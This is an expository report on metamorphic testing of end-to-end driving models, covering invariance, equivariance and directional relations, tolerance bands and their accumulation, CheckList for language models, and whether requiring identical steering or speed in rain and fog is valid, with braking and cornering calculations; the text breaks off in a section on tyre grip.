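# Invariance, equivariance and tolerance thresholds in metamorphic tests of driving perception

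## Testing a driving model without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. The tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Researchers have used the method on compilers, search engines and map services, and since about 2017 on the neural networks that steer cars. In a typical driving test, the tester adds fog to a photograph of a road and checks whether the network still steers in about the same direction.

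Such a test requires a person to write a rule for how the two steering angles should compare, but it doesn't require a record of the right angle.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. For a program that sorts names, a tester can often just look down the list. Many other programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, and this is called the oracle problem.

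The usual illustration is a program that computes the sine of an angle. If it returns 0.6074 for 37.4 degrees, few people could tell whether that is right without a second program, which might be wrong too. But the sine function has a symmetry, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a correct program must return −0.6074 for −37.4 degrees. If it returns −0.5874, the tester knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, without knowing the correct value of either.

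In metamorphic testing, 37.4 degrees is called the source input. The tester applies a known transformation to it, here a change of sign, to get the follow-up input, −37.4 degrees. The equation is the metamorphic relation, which specifies how a system's outputs on two or more related inputs should be related. *Using JML Runtime Assertion Checking to Automate Metamorphic Testing* (2008) describes the general method. Given an input x and its output f(x), the tester constructs a new input x′ whose output f(x′) can be predicted from f(x).

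Formal definitions typically require a metamorphic relation to hold for every correct program. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines one as "a necessary property" of the function under test, over a sequence of inputs and their outputs. A program without that property is therefore incorrect, which is why a tester can call a violation a fault.

Failing the test shows that a program is wrong, but passing shows very little by itself. A program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), and so does one that returns the angle unchanged. Testers therefore normally use several relations and many inputs.

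The inference also assumes that the person who wrote the relation got it right. A tester who writes sin(x + 180°) = sin(x) will fail every correct sine program on nearly every angle, because the true identity has a minus sign. A relation is false if a correctly behaving system would violate it on some inputs in use. Even true identities pose a smaller difficulty. sin(π − x) equals sin(x) exactly, but a computer ordinarily stores π rounded to about sixteen digits, so a correct program can return two values that differ in the last digits. The tester has to decide how much difference to allow. Neither problem is serious for the sine function, because the tester can look up the identity in a textbook and set the allowance from the machine's precision, but there is no such textbook for driving.

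### Where the method comes from

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method and its name in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Testers give a lot of attention to tests that reveal errors but usually ignore those that pass, although the program may well contain faults that the passing tests missed. Chen, Cheung and Yiu thought this was wasteful, so they proposed assuming that the program is still faulty and building new tests from the ones it had passed. They called the approach metamorphic because the new test cases evolve from the old ones. It also worked without an oracle, and they cited the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker's point that an oracle is often unavailable in practice.

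One example from Chen and his co-authors is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can check the answer by hand. But if the links work in both directions, the shortest distance from c to a must equal the shortest distance from a to c. And if the reported route passes through b, the distance from c to b plus the distance from b to a must equal the distance from c to a. They planted a fault in one line of such a program, which then returned a route of length 34. The reversed query and the two part-queries together exposed the fault.

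The first paper on the subject excludes directed networks from the reversed-query relation, because a link in such a network may run one way only. In a town with one-way streets, the drive home can be longer than the drive out, so a correct route-finder can violate the relation. Whether a relation holds can therefore depend on the environment in which the program has to work. Another of the paper's examples has no such condition, since swapping two equations in a system of linear equations always leaves the solution unchanged.

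### Models that turn an image into a steering angle

Most automated driving systems divide the work among separate modules. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design, in which sensors collect data, a perception module finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in it, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end model combines perception, planning and control in one learned module. The simplest case, and the one that matters most for metamorphic testing, is a single neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle.

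Engineers usually train such a network by imitation. They record a human driver, pair each video frame with the driver's steering angle, and adjust the network until its angles come close to the driver's. The chipmaker NVIDIA published an influential network of this type in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Around the same time, the online school Udacity ran a public contest in predicting steering angles, which produced a dataset and a set of trained networks that anyone could download. Most early metamorphic studies of driving used them.

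The Udacity data includes a steering angle chosen by a human driver for every frame, but this doesn't solve the oracle problem, partly because the recording is so narrow. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give its size as 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images at twenty frames a second, or about 28 minutes of driving for training and less than five for testing. All the test images are sunny. If a tester adds fog to one of them, the data has no record of how a human would steer in that fog.

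The recorded steering angle is a poor oracle even for its own frame. Ul Haq and his co-authors plotted the driver's angles over the whole test drive and found that they fluctuate constantly. They treated angles of more than three degrees as real bends and attributed the smaller fluctuations to natural human driving, which produces them on straight roads too. If the driver had corrected half a second later, the same image would have a different recorded angle, and the driving would have been just as good. At a junction, the image may not even be enough to determine the direction, because it shows the roads to the left and right but not where the driver wants to go. For that reason, the networks in *SSIL* (2023), a study of training without recorded driver commands, receive a route instruction along with the image.

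Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, concluded that there is "usually no single correct steering angle for a given image". They and the later *DeepRoad* (2018) required the steering to stay the same, within an error bound, when the weather in the image changed.

Whether a steering angle is good depends on where the car ends up, which a single image cannot show. NVIDIA's engineers therefore scored their network in a simulator by counting how often the car strayed more than a metre from the centre line. This is closed-loop testing, in which the model's outputs drive a vehicle and so affect the images it receives next. Open-loop testing only scores the outputs on recorded images. The two methods can give very different results. Ul Haq and colleagues tested two Udacity networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, on fifty simulated drives each. They accepted an open-loop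 result if the average error was below 2.5 degrees, and a closed-loop result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Autumn passed in open loop but failed in closed loop on 22 of its fifty drives, and Chauffeur did so on 17. Neither network failed in open loop but passed in closed loop on any drive. In one of the drives where the results differed, the error was under one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than a metre and a half off centre because the small errors had added up.

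A metamorphic test of steering on recorded images is an open-loop test, so it has this weakness too. The model's steering angles for the original and transformed images can agree closely and both be wrong.

The leading research models of 2026 differ in kind from the Udacity networks, which had between about 2,000 and 19,000 neurons by Tian and colleagues' count. Models such as those in *LaWanle* (2026) and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) output a planned path, which a separate controller can turn into steering, and researchers test them in closed loop. In some scenarios of the benchmark that *Comfortably Stuck* examined, the controller overrode the model's own steering in more than half of all frames.

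### Two steering angles

A car has two steering angles, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. The road-wheel angle is how far the front wheels are turned, and the steering-wheel angle is how far the driver has turned the steering wheel. The steering ratio is the steering-wheel angle divided by the road-wheel angle, and it depends on the car. *SSIL* gives 15.8 for the Audi Q7 e-tron and 15.2 for the Renault Zoe, and Auburn University lists 14.8 for a Lincoln MKZ. So the driver of an ordinary car turns the steering wheel about 15 degrees to turn the front wheels by one degree.

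This makes a threshold in degrees meaningless unless we know which angle it refers to. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, used 2.5 degrees. In the geometry that *SSIL* uses, the sine of the road-wheel angle equals the distance between the axles, 2.994 metres for the Audi, divided by the radius of the turn. If the Audi's front wheels turn by 2.5 degrees, the radius is about 69 metres, which is a sharp bend. If the steering wheel turns by 2.5 degrees, the front wheels turn by only 0.16 degrees and the radius is nearly 1,100 metres, a curve that a passenger on a motorway might not notice.

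The Udacity data gives steering values without a unit, so what they measure is not quite settled. Tian and colleagues took them to be road-wheel angles, divided by a maximum of 25 degrees so that they fall between −1 and 1. Ul Haq and colleagues did the same, and said in a footnote that they had found no explicit statement of the unit anywhere else. If the values instead describe the angle of the steering wheel, the thresholds that these studies state in degrees correspond to much smaller movements of the car than they appear to.

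Scaling causes a similar confusion. Tian and colleagues read a difference of 0.1 between two outputs as 2.5 degrees. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA and wrote steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the same 0.1 would be seven degrees. CARLA works with road-wheel angles directly, so the steering ratio does not enter the calculation. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points to a cleaner choice, the inverse of the turning radius, which does not depend on the car's geometry and is zero on a straight road. Most of the steering models it covers still predict an angle.

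### What a tester has to decide

Suppose a model turns the road wheels 4.0 degrees to the right on a clear image of a bend, and 4.6 degrees on the same image with fog added. Even if the fog is entirely realistic, these two numbers alone do not determine whether the model passes the test.

If good drivers steer differently in clear air and in fog, a relation that requires the same steering in both is false, and breaking it is no evidence of a fault. Several other natural-looking relations are open to this doubt, since good drivers slow down in heavy rain, and flipping an image left to right puts the traffic on the other side of the road. A relation also doesn't have to require the same output. A flipped image seems to call for opposite steering, and a reasonable rule for speed at night might be only that the car go no faster than by day. The 0.6-degree difference in steering may be within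 a careful driver's normal variation, or it may be enough, if it lasts, to take the car out of its lane. Someone therefore has to decide, for every relation in a driving test, whether it is true, what form it should take, and how much departure from it to allow.

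## Invariance, equivariance, tolerance and directional relations defined

One equation covers most of the metamorphic relations that testers use on driving models:

f(Tx) = S f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the source input, T is the transformation that produces the follow-up input, and S is the change the tester expects in the output. If the relation holds, applying T to the image and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then applying S to its output. In the sine relation sin(−x) = −sin(x), T changes the sign of the input and S changes the sign of the output. *DeepRoad*, which writes the equation with other letters, adds the example sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), where T adds a full turn and S leaves the output unchanged.

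### The forms a relation can take

In an invariance relation, S leaves the output unchanged, so f(Tx) = f(x). For example, if T adds fog, the steering angle should not change.

In an equivariance relation, S changes the output in a fixed, known way. (This report treats invariance and equivariance separately because that makes driving tests easier to discuss, although mathematicians usually count invariance as a special case of equivariance.) The most common example is the mirror relation, in which T flips the image left to right and S changes the sign of the steering angle, so f(Tx) = −f(x). A model that steers 4 degrees left for an image of a bend should steer 4 degrees right for the flipped image.

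The correct S depends on how the model encodes its output. Changing the sign works only because zero means straight ahead. If the steering output ran from 0 (full left) to 1 (full right), S would have to turn y into 1 − y.

T and S are separate operations, even when they share a name. Flipping an image moves its pixels, while flipping an angle changes its sign. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines equivariance for neural networks in this way, with each transformation acting on inputs by one rule and on outputs by another. The theory covers transformations that have an inverse. Flipping an image twice restores it, so applying S twice must restore the original angle, as changing the sign does. Fog has no such inverse, but a metamorphic test doesn't need one because it only goes from the source input to the follow-up.

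A directional relation is an inequality, such as speed(night) < speed(day). It specifies which way the output should change but not by how much. The tester can strengthen it by setting a minimum change, such as requiring the car to drive at least 10 km/h slower at night, or weaken it by requiring only that the car drive no faster at night than by day.

Steering has directional relations too. In *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*, Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pasted a car into Udacity images at various positions and checked whether the network steered towards it. They ignored steering changes of up to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Chauffeur steered towards a car travelling ahead of it in 8.0% of the test images, Autumn in 5.2%, and a third Udacity network, Rambo, in 4.9%.

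Exact equality is too much to ask of a neural network, and a slightly different steering angle may still be safe, which is why *DeepRoad* allows an error bound. With such a bound, the relation takes its tolerance form:

|f(Tx) − S f(x)| ≤ ε

The number ε is the width of the tolerance band. For the mirror relation, where S changes the sign, the left-hand side becomes |f(Tx) + f(x)|.

| Relation | Exact form | Form with a margin | Driving example |
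|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(Tx) = f(x) | f(Tx) within ε of f(x) | Same steering in fog |
| Mirror | f(Tx) = −f(x) | f(Tx) within ε of −f(x) | Opposite steering in a flipped image |
| Directional | f(Tx) < f(x) | f(Tx) ≤ f(x) − m, where m is a minimum change | Slower at night |

Another of Luu and colleagues' experiments suggests how much the band matters. They pasted a red, blue or grey car into the lane ahead and compared the steering for the blue and grey cars with that for the red one. The colour shouldn't matter, so this is an invariance relation. They counted violations only on straight stretches of road, which made up 75.9% of the images. When any difference counted as a violation, Chauffeur violated the relation in all of these straight-road images, or 75.9% of the total. Rambo was at 75.8% and Autumn at 65.6%. When they ignored differences of up to 0.08, Chauffeur fell to 18.9%,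 Autumn to 0.6% and Rambo to 0.1%. Rambo therefore looks as bad as Chauffeur under exact equality but nearly perfect with a band. If the Udacity scale is what Tian and colleagues took it to be, 0.08 is two degrees at the road wheels.

The band also affects whether a relation is true. If good drivers steer up to half a degree differently in fog, a relation that requires identical steering is false, but the same relation with a one-degree band is true.

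### Inputs, distances and units

To make the equation a complete requirement, a tester also has to specify the inputs on which it should hold, how to measure the distance between two outputs, and the unit of that distance.

Wang and colleagues use handwritten digits to show that, with the same T and S, a relation can be true for some inputs and false for others. Turning a 0 or an 8 upside down leaves the correct label unchanged, but a 6 becomes a 9, so a relation that requires the same label is false for the 6. An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so the relation compares a normal input with one that a digit classifier wouldn't normally meet. They define these three cases separately for each pair of an input and a transformation. A driving tester can do something similar by restricting a relation to, say, daytime images with visible lane markings, darkened by no more than a stated amount.

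Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, address the same problem in a system that checks metamorphic relations while the car is moving and treats large violations as a warning. They consider a follow-up image valid if the driving model ought to be able to handle it, because an unrealistic image would produce large differences of no practical use. They darken, blur and add noise to the camera image, and tuned the strength of these changes to stay within what they expected the network to tolerate. This tuning suits a warning system, which should not raise warnings in normal driving, but it would make a test circular, because the tester would be leaving out the images on which the model is most likely to fail.

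The notation f(x) also assumes that the output depends only on x. Chauffeur predicts the steering from the previous 100 images, so x has to be the whole sequence. Adding fog to all 100 images is a different test from adding it only to the last one. Ayerdi and colleagues point out that comparing a network's outputs on real and transformed images requires two sets of internal state if the network has memory, one for each set of images.

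The obvious distance between two steering angles is their absolute difference. The choice is less obvious for models that output a planned path. Suppose a path has ten points. In one follow-up, all ten points move 20 centimetres to the left. In another, nine points stay where they were and the last moves two metres. The average shift is 20 centimetres in both cases, but the largest shift in the second is two metres. With a tolerance band of half a metre, the second path passes if the tester measures the average shift and fails if they measure the largest.

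If the band is in degrees, the tester also has to state whether it refers to the angle of the road wheels or of the steering wheel.

### Why small differences add up

Suppose a tester adds fog to an image in ten steps and allows the steering to change by up to 1 degree at each step. The model steers 4 degrees on the clear image and 1 degree more after each step, reaching 14 degrees after the tenth. It passes all ten comparisons, although the fog has changed its steering by 10 degrees in total. With a tolerance of ε per step, n steps allow a total change of up to n × ε.

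This happens because closeness, unlike equality, is not transitive. If a is within 1 degree of b and b is within 1 degree of c, a and c can be 2 degrees apart.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in experiments on the sense of weight. People could not tell 10 grammes from 11, or 11 from 12, but they could easily tell 10 from 12. He wrote the results as A = B, B = C and A < C, which is a contradiction if the equals sign has its usual meaning. He resolved it by supposing that A really does differ from B, and that our senses are too coarse to detect the difference.

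The sorites paradox also depends on repeating a harmless step. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but if that is always true, a single grain is still a heap. The paradox is difficult because "heap" has no agreed boundary, so it is hard to name the step at which the reasoning goes wrong. The fog example is much easier to resolve. Its only mistake is to treat "within 1 degree" as "the same", and the tester can measure the total change by subtracting the first steering angle from the last.

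The mathematician E. C. Zeeman formalised this kind of closeness. According to *Tolerance spaces* (2012), a history of the idea, he coined the term "tolerance space" in 1961 while modelling visual perception. *Tolerance Automata* (Arbib, 1967) restates Zeeman's definition of a tolerance as any relation that is reflexive (everything is close to itself) and symmetric (if a is close to b, then b is close to a). A tolerance space is a set together with such a relation. Arbib's example is the visual field, where two points are within tolerance if the eye cannot distinguish them.

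The definition deliberately leaves out transitivity. Sossinsky (1986), in *Tolerance Space Theory and Some Applications*, calls its absence "the crux of the matter". He also defines a k-fold tolerance, under which two things are close if a chain of k steps connects them, each within the original tolerance. For angles with a 1-degree tolerance, the ten-fold tolerance is "within 10 degrees". A tester who checks the ten fog steps one at a time has therefore established only that the angle in the thickest fog is within 10 degrees of the starting angle.

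A band on each step is useful for testing whether the output jumps. Suppose a model steers 4 degrees through five levels of fog and 6.5 degrees at the sixth. Comparing neighbouring images shows exactly where the change occurs. But if the requirement is that fog should not affect the steering, the tester has to compare every foggy image with the clear one. With a 1-degree band measured from the clear image, the model passes only if its steering changes by no more than 1 degree, even in the thickest fog.

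Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the other. If one level of fog moves the steering a degree to the left of the original and the next level moves it a degree to the right, both images pass against the clear one, but their steering angles differ by 2 degrees. A tester could try to limit the total change by using a smaller band for each step, such as 0.1 degrees for ten steps. The result would then depend on how finely the tester had divided the fog, and a model whose steering shifted by 0.3 degrees at the first step and then stayed constant would fail.

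Luu and colleagues give an example of two follow-up images that both pass against the same source, although the model, Autumn, steers left in one and right in the other. Autumn output 0.02, slightly to the left, both on an empty road and with a red car ahead. With a blue car ahead it output −0.09, which is to the right. Both follow-up outputs were within the band of 0.12 around the source output. They differ from each other by 0.11, so comparing them directly shows a violation only if the band is narrower, such as the 0.08 in the colour experiment. Luu and colleagues regard the change from left to right as undesirable in itself. That seems a little strong, since both angles are small and a change of the same size on one side of zero would move the car just as much.

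The same study also added snow in five increasing amounts and used the safer kind of comparison, checking each image against one with no snow. The violation rates barely changed with the amount of snow. Chauffeur's was 38.6% in the lightest snow and 34.6% in the heaviest, Rambo's was 15.8% in both, and Autumn's went from 1.2% to 1.7%. The rates should have climbed if the errors had built up gradually. Most of the effect apparently came with the lightest snow, so gradual drift was less of a problem for these networks than it could be in theory.

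Arbib's paper also covers the widest possible tolerance, which counts every pair of things as close and which he calls a "smudge". Every machine satisfies it, and he notes that theorems about it are often vacuous. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, a band of 2 is a smudge, since no two outputs can differ by more than 2.

### Models that pass without steering

Suppose a model ignores the camera and always outputs the same steering angle, c. Then f(Tx) = f(x) = c for every transformation T. The model satisfies every invariance relation exactly, including those for weather, brightness and the colour of other cars, even though it would drive off the road at a bend.

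Most of these models fail the mirror relation, because it requires c = −c, which only zero satisfies. With a tolerance band ε, the condition becomes 2|c| ≤ ε, so a 1-degree band allows any constant of up to half a degree. A model that always outputs zero passes both the mirror relation and every invariance relation.

More plausible models can pass for the same reason. If a model steers correctly except for a constant error of 3 degrees to the right, the error cancels out in any invariance test. The mirror relation would reveal it, because the two outputs would be 6 degrees away from being opposites. But a model that turns only half as far as it should on every bend passes both kinds of test whenever a correct model would.

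Halving a model's steering outputs halves how much they change when the input is altered. If fog changes a model's steering by 1.6 degrees, the model fails a 1-degree tolerance band, but a version that steers half as much changes by 0.8 degrees and passes. A tester who ranks models by their number of violations may therefore favor those that steer less, and a fall in violations after retraining might only mean that the model has become less responsive.

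Invariance tests therefore need to be combined with other tests, such as an accuracy test that compares the model's outputs with recorded human steering. The accuracy test has to include enough bends. Luu and colleagues classed a stretch as curved if the human's steering value was above 0.2, and only 24.1% of their images qualified. A model that always output zero would be fairly close to the human on most of the rest.

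The other option is a directional test, whose result can depend on whether the inequality is strict. A model that outputs a constant speed fails "slower at night than by day" but passes "no faster at night than by day". A similar test for steering could require a larger angle on a sharper bend. It would catch every constant output but miss the model that turns half as far as it should, because half of a larger angle is still larger than half of a smaller one. Only a well-chosen minimum change in angle or an accuracy test would find that fault.

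### CheckList

Researchers who test language models use the same forms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool with three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks accuracy on a small set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the name of a city in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the complaint, the model should not rate it as more positive. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's ways of altering inputs for use with large language models.

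Ribeiro and colleagues found many violations in commercial products. Google's sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location. Adding clearly negative phrases made its score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

CheckList also uses tolerance bands. A model fails an invariance test only if its predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. For two of the models, a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds counted as neutral. For these models, a change from 0.32 to 0.35 passes because the movement is small, even though the label changes from negative to neutral. A change from 0.70 to 0.95 passes because the label is still positive. Steering angles have no labels, so a driving test that compares them depends only on whether the change stays within the tolerance band.

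The directional tests on sentiment also allow the score to move by up to 0.1 in the wrong direction. They are therefore the weak kind of directional relation, and a model that gave every message the same score would pass them. Some of CheckList's other directional tests require a particular answer. When a model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, changing a name in one question should make their meanings different, while paraphrasing a question should keep its meaning the same. A model that always answers "different" would pass the name test but fail the paraphrase test.

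Ribeiro and colleagues recommend using all three types of test for each ability where possible, and their results on this task support that. They trained the language model BERT to compare questions, and it failed between 4.4% and 18.2% of the cases in each invariance test. It also failed 98% of the minimum functionality cases in which the two questions differed only in the words "before" and "after", such as whether eating before 10pm is unhealthy and whether eating after 10pm is unhealthy. The model was mostly stable under changes that didn't matter, but only the tests with known answers showed that it also ignored an important change.

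## Should a good driver behave the same in rain and fog?

*DeepRoad* states its weather relation broadly. However the weather in a scene changes, the "driving behaviors are expected to be consistent" with those in the original, and the study applied this to hard rain and heavy snow. Any driving instructor would object, since learners are taught to slow down in such weather. The objection goes like this:

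- A metamorphic relation is a real requirement only if every correctly behaving system satisfies it.
- The right way to drive depends on how well the tyres grip and how far ahead the driver can see.
- Rain and fog change grip and visibility.
- So a relation that requires the same behaviour in rain and fog is false.

The definition of a metamorphic relation requires it to hold for every correct system. A tester could drop this requirement and treat "the same in the rain" as a rule of thumb for finding suspicious cases for a person to check. This is reasonable, but a violation would then be only a reason to investigate rather than evidence of a fault.

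The argument is incomplete because correct driving can depend on grip and still stay within the tolerance band when it rains. Speed, following distance and steering also needn't depend on the weather to the same extent, so the objection has to be quantified separately for each output.

### Grip and speed

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed in metres per second, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, the greatest force the tyres can exert along the road divided by the weight on them. Plausible round values are 0.7 for dry asphalt and 0.4 for wet, though worn tyres or deep water can make the wet value much lower. From 100 km/h, the car needs about 56 m on the dry road and 98 m on the wet one. A driver who wants to stop within 56 m in the wet has to slow to about 76 km/h.

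The driver also takes time to react. If the brakes come on after one second, a car travelling at 100 km/h on the dry road stops in 84 m. To stop in the same distance on the wet road, it can travel at 79 km/h. This is slightly higher than the speed calculated from braking distance alone, because a slower car also covers less distance while the driver reacts.

British guidance is more pessimistic than these friction values. In the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, stopping distances are at least twice as long on wet roads as on dry ones, and can be ten times as long on ice and snow. A driver travelling at 100 km/h would have to slow to 71 km/h to brake within the same distance as on a dry road if braking distances doubled, and to 32 km/h if they grew tenfold.

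French law lowers the motorway speed limit from 130 km/h to 110 km/h in rain. By the formula, this reduction in speed keeps the braking distance unchanged if friction falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If friction fell to 0.4, the speed would have to drop to 98 km/h to keep the distance the same. A driver doing 105 km/h on a dry motorway may legally continue at that speed when the rain starts, so the law alone makes "same speed in the rain" false only for cars that were going faster than 110 km/h.

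Most drivers slow down, but by less than the braking formula suggests. The US Federal Highway Administration reports that average freeway speed drops by 3 to 16% in heavy rain, 10 to 12% in low visibility and 5 to 40% in heavy snow. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, speed must fall by 24% to keep the braking distance the same as on a dry road. But an automated car shouldn't be judged by what the average driver does. If people slow down too little, the car should probably slow down more than they do, which is even further from holding its speed constant.

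Grip doesn't always limit speed, though. In a queue moving at 20 km/h, a car needs about 2 m to brake on a dry road and 4 m on a wet one, and a good driver might reasonably ignore the difference. The relation is still false in general, because it fails on a wet motorway.

### Visibility and speed

Fog has much less effect on the tyres, but it shortens the view. Under the Highway Code, drivers in fog should be able to pull up well within the distance they can see clearly. The highest speed that could meet this rule is the solution of

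vt + v² / (2μg) = s

where t is the reaction time and s is the distance the driver can see. With 50 m of visibility, a one-second reaction and dry grip, v is about 73 km/h. Fog often leaves the road damp, and with a friction of 0.4 the answer falls to 59 km/h. French law is a little stricter than either figure, with a limit of 50 km/h on all roads when visibility is below 50 m.

Thin fog may not require any slowing. With 200 m of visibility on a dry road, the formula gives a maximum of 166 km/h, which is above nearly every speed limit. At 100 m the maximum is 111 km/h, close to Britain's motorway limit of 70 mph (113 km/h). On a fast, dry road, "same speed in fog" therefore starts to fail at about the point where British drivers must switch on their headlights, which is when visibility drops below roughly 100 m. It fails in thinner fog for anyone who reacts more slowly or wants a margin.

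A similar argument applies to darkness. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) based a directional relation on a German rule that people should drive more slowly at night, because they cannot see as far and have less time to stop. Both reasons also apply to fog. For rain, however, Deng and colleagues kept the older relation, in which the steering stays the same, so that they could compare their tool with DeepTest and DeepRoad.

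### The rules for automated vehicles

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorway-type roads, at up to 130 km/h. It requires these systems to adapt their speed to conditions such as bad weather. It distinguishes the top speed that the manufacturer declares for ideal conditions from the top speed that the system may use in current conditions. A system that satisfied a same-speed relation in all weather would have trouble getting approval.

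The regulation contains a table of minimum sensor ranges for different top speeds. A declared top speed of 130 km/h requires a range of at least 150 m, 100 km/h requires 90 m and 70 km/h requires 50 m, all assuming that the car brakes at 5 m/s². If the actual range or braking ability is worse, the system must lower its top speed. A car whose sensors reach only 50 m in fog would have to keep to about 70 km/h, which is close to the 73 km/h from the stopping formula.

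How much a car should slow down in rain or fog depends on how well its sensors work in those conditions. Fog that blocks a camera's view may have little effect on radar, so two correctly behaving cars could drive at different speeds in the same fog. This makes it harder to specify a single correct reduction in speed, but it doesn't support the claim that cars shouldn't slow down at all.

The gap to the car in front is less clear-cut. Up to 60 km/h, the United Nations regulation sets a minimum gap that depends on the vehicle's type and speed, with no separate figure for wet roads. For a car at 60 km/h, it is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m. Using the same minimum in the wet makes some sense, because if both cars brake on the same wet road with equally good tyres, both take longer to stop by the same amount. The car behind then needs extra room only for its reaction time, as in the dry.

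But tyres differ, and the difference matters more when grip is low. At 60 km/h on a dry road, a car with a friction coefficient of 0.7 needs 2.5 m more to stop than a car ahead with 0.8. On a wet road, with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.5, the car behind needs 7 m more. The Highway Code also tells drivers to keep well back in the wet so that they can see more and plan further ahead. "Same gap in the rain" therefore looks false too, though good driving may require a smaller change than the braking distances suggest.

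A UN forum adopted newer rules for fully self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The part that would become Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

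The January draft of these rules required a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. An earlier drafting proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), would have put the requirements on speed and distance under a general duty to adapt driving to the conditions. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe an approach that relies more on each manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the vehicle is safe) than on strict pass/fail tests. Under this approach, it is largely up to manufacturers to justify how much a vehicle should slow down in a given amount of rain.

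### Rain in the picture and water on the road

Rain changes the grip of a real road, but a metamorphic test works on images, and an image can show rain in the air without water on the ground. Tian and colleagues made their rain with Adobe Photoshop filters, and *DeepRoad* criticises the result as a group of lines added over the original photograph. The asphalt under the lines may still look dry. A good driver should probably slow down anyway, since the road won't stay dry for long, but the picture is ambiguous in a way that real weather usually isn't.

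*DeepRoad* used a neural network trained on video of real rain and snow to redraw the whole scene, including the road surface. The resulting images look much more like real weather, but that realism also better justifies a change in driving, which makes a broad "same behaviour" relation harder to defend.

At one point, *DeepRoad* states the relation more carefully, saying that the direction should be roughly the same on fine and rainy days "for the same road condition". If "road condition" includes wetness, the relation applies to very few rainy days, but the phrase may mean only the same stretch of road.

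### The steering-only defence

The best defence of the early studies is that they never tested speed. Tian and colleagues and *DeepRoad* both looked only at the steering angle, and a car has to follow the same curve whether the road is wet or dry. The United Nations regulation similarly makes speed depend on the weather, but its basic duty to keep the car inside its lane has no exception for rain.

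I would be wrong to call the angle strictly constant, however, because the steering that a bend requires depends a little on speed. A standard approximation for steady cornering is

steering = L/R + K·a

where L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), R is the radius of the bend, a is the sideways acceleration in g and K is a property of the car called the understeer gradient. The first term comes from geometry alone, and at walking pace it is all the car needs. At higher speeds, the tyres have to point slightly away from their direction of travel to produce a sideways force. In most cars this angle is larger at the front than at the back, so the driver has to turn the front wheels further, and K measures how much further.

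For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a K of 3 degrees per g, on a bend with a radius of 200 m, L/R is 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the sideways acceleration is 0.32 g, which adds about 1.0 degree and makes the road-wheel angle 1.8 degrees. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it is 0.20 g, which adds 0.6 degrees and makes the angle 1.4 degrees. A driver who slows down this much for the rain therefore turns the road wheels about a third of a degree less on the same bend, or about five degrees less at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15.

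So exact invariance is false even for steering. But a third of a degree is small compared with the bands testers use. Deng and colleagues allowed 1.39 degrees at the road wheels, and Luu and colleagues' band was probably about two degrees. In this example, no amount of slowing could move the steering outside even a one-degree band, because a car creeping round the bend still needs 0.8 degrees of steering, just under one degree less than at 25 m/s.

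In an open-loop test, it isn't clear that the angle should drop. The tester adds rain to a frame recorded at 25 m/s, which doesn't change the car's speed. The right angle at that speed is about 1.8 degrees, and 1.4 becomes right only once the driver has slowed down. But a network trained on people driving in real rain would have seen such bends mostly at lower speeds, and could reasonably output 1.4. Both answers seem defensible to me, so the band should be at least wide enough to accept both. A model that outputs the inverse of the turning radius avoids the problem, since 1/200 per metre describes this bend at any speed.

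### When the tyres run out of grip

The cornering formula works only while the tyres have grip to spare. Taking the bend at 25 m/s uses 46% of the available grip on the dry road but 80% on the wet one. Slowing to 20 m/s lowers the wet figure to 51%, close to the dry figure at 25 m/s.

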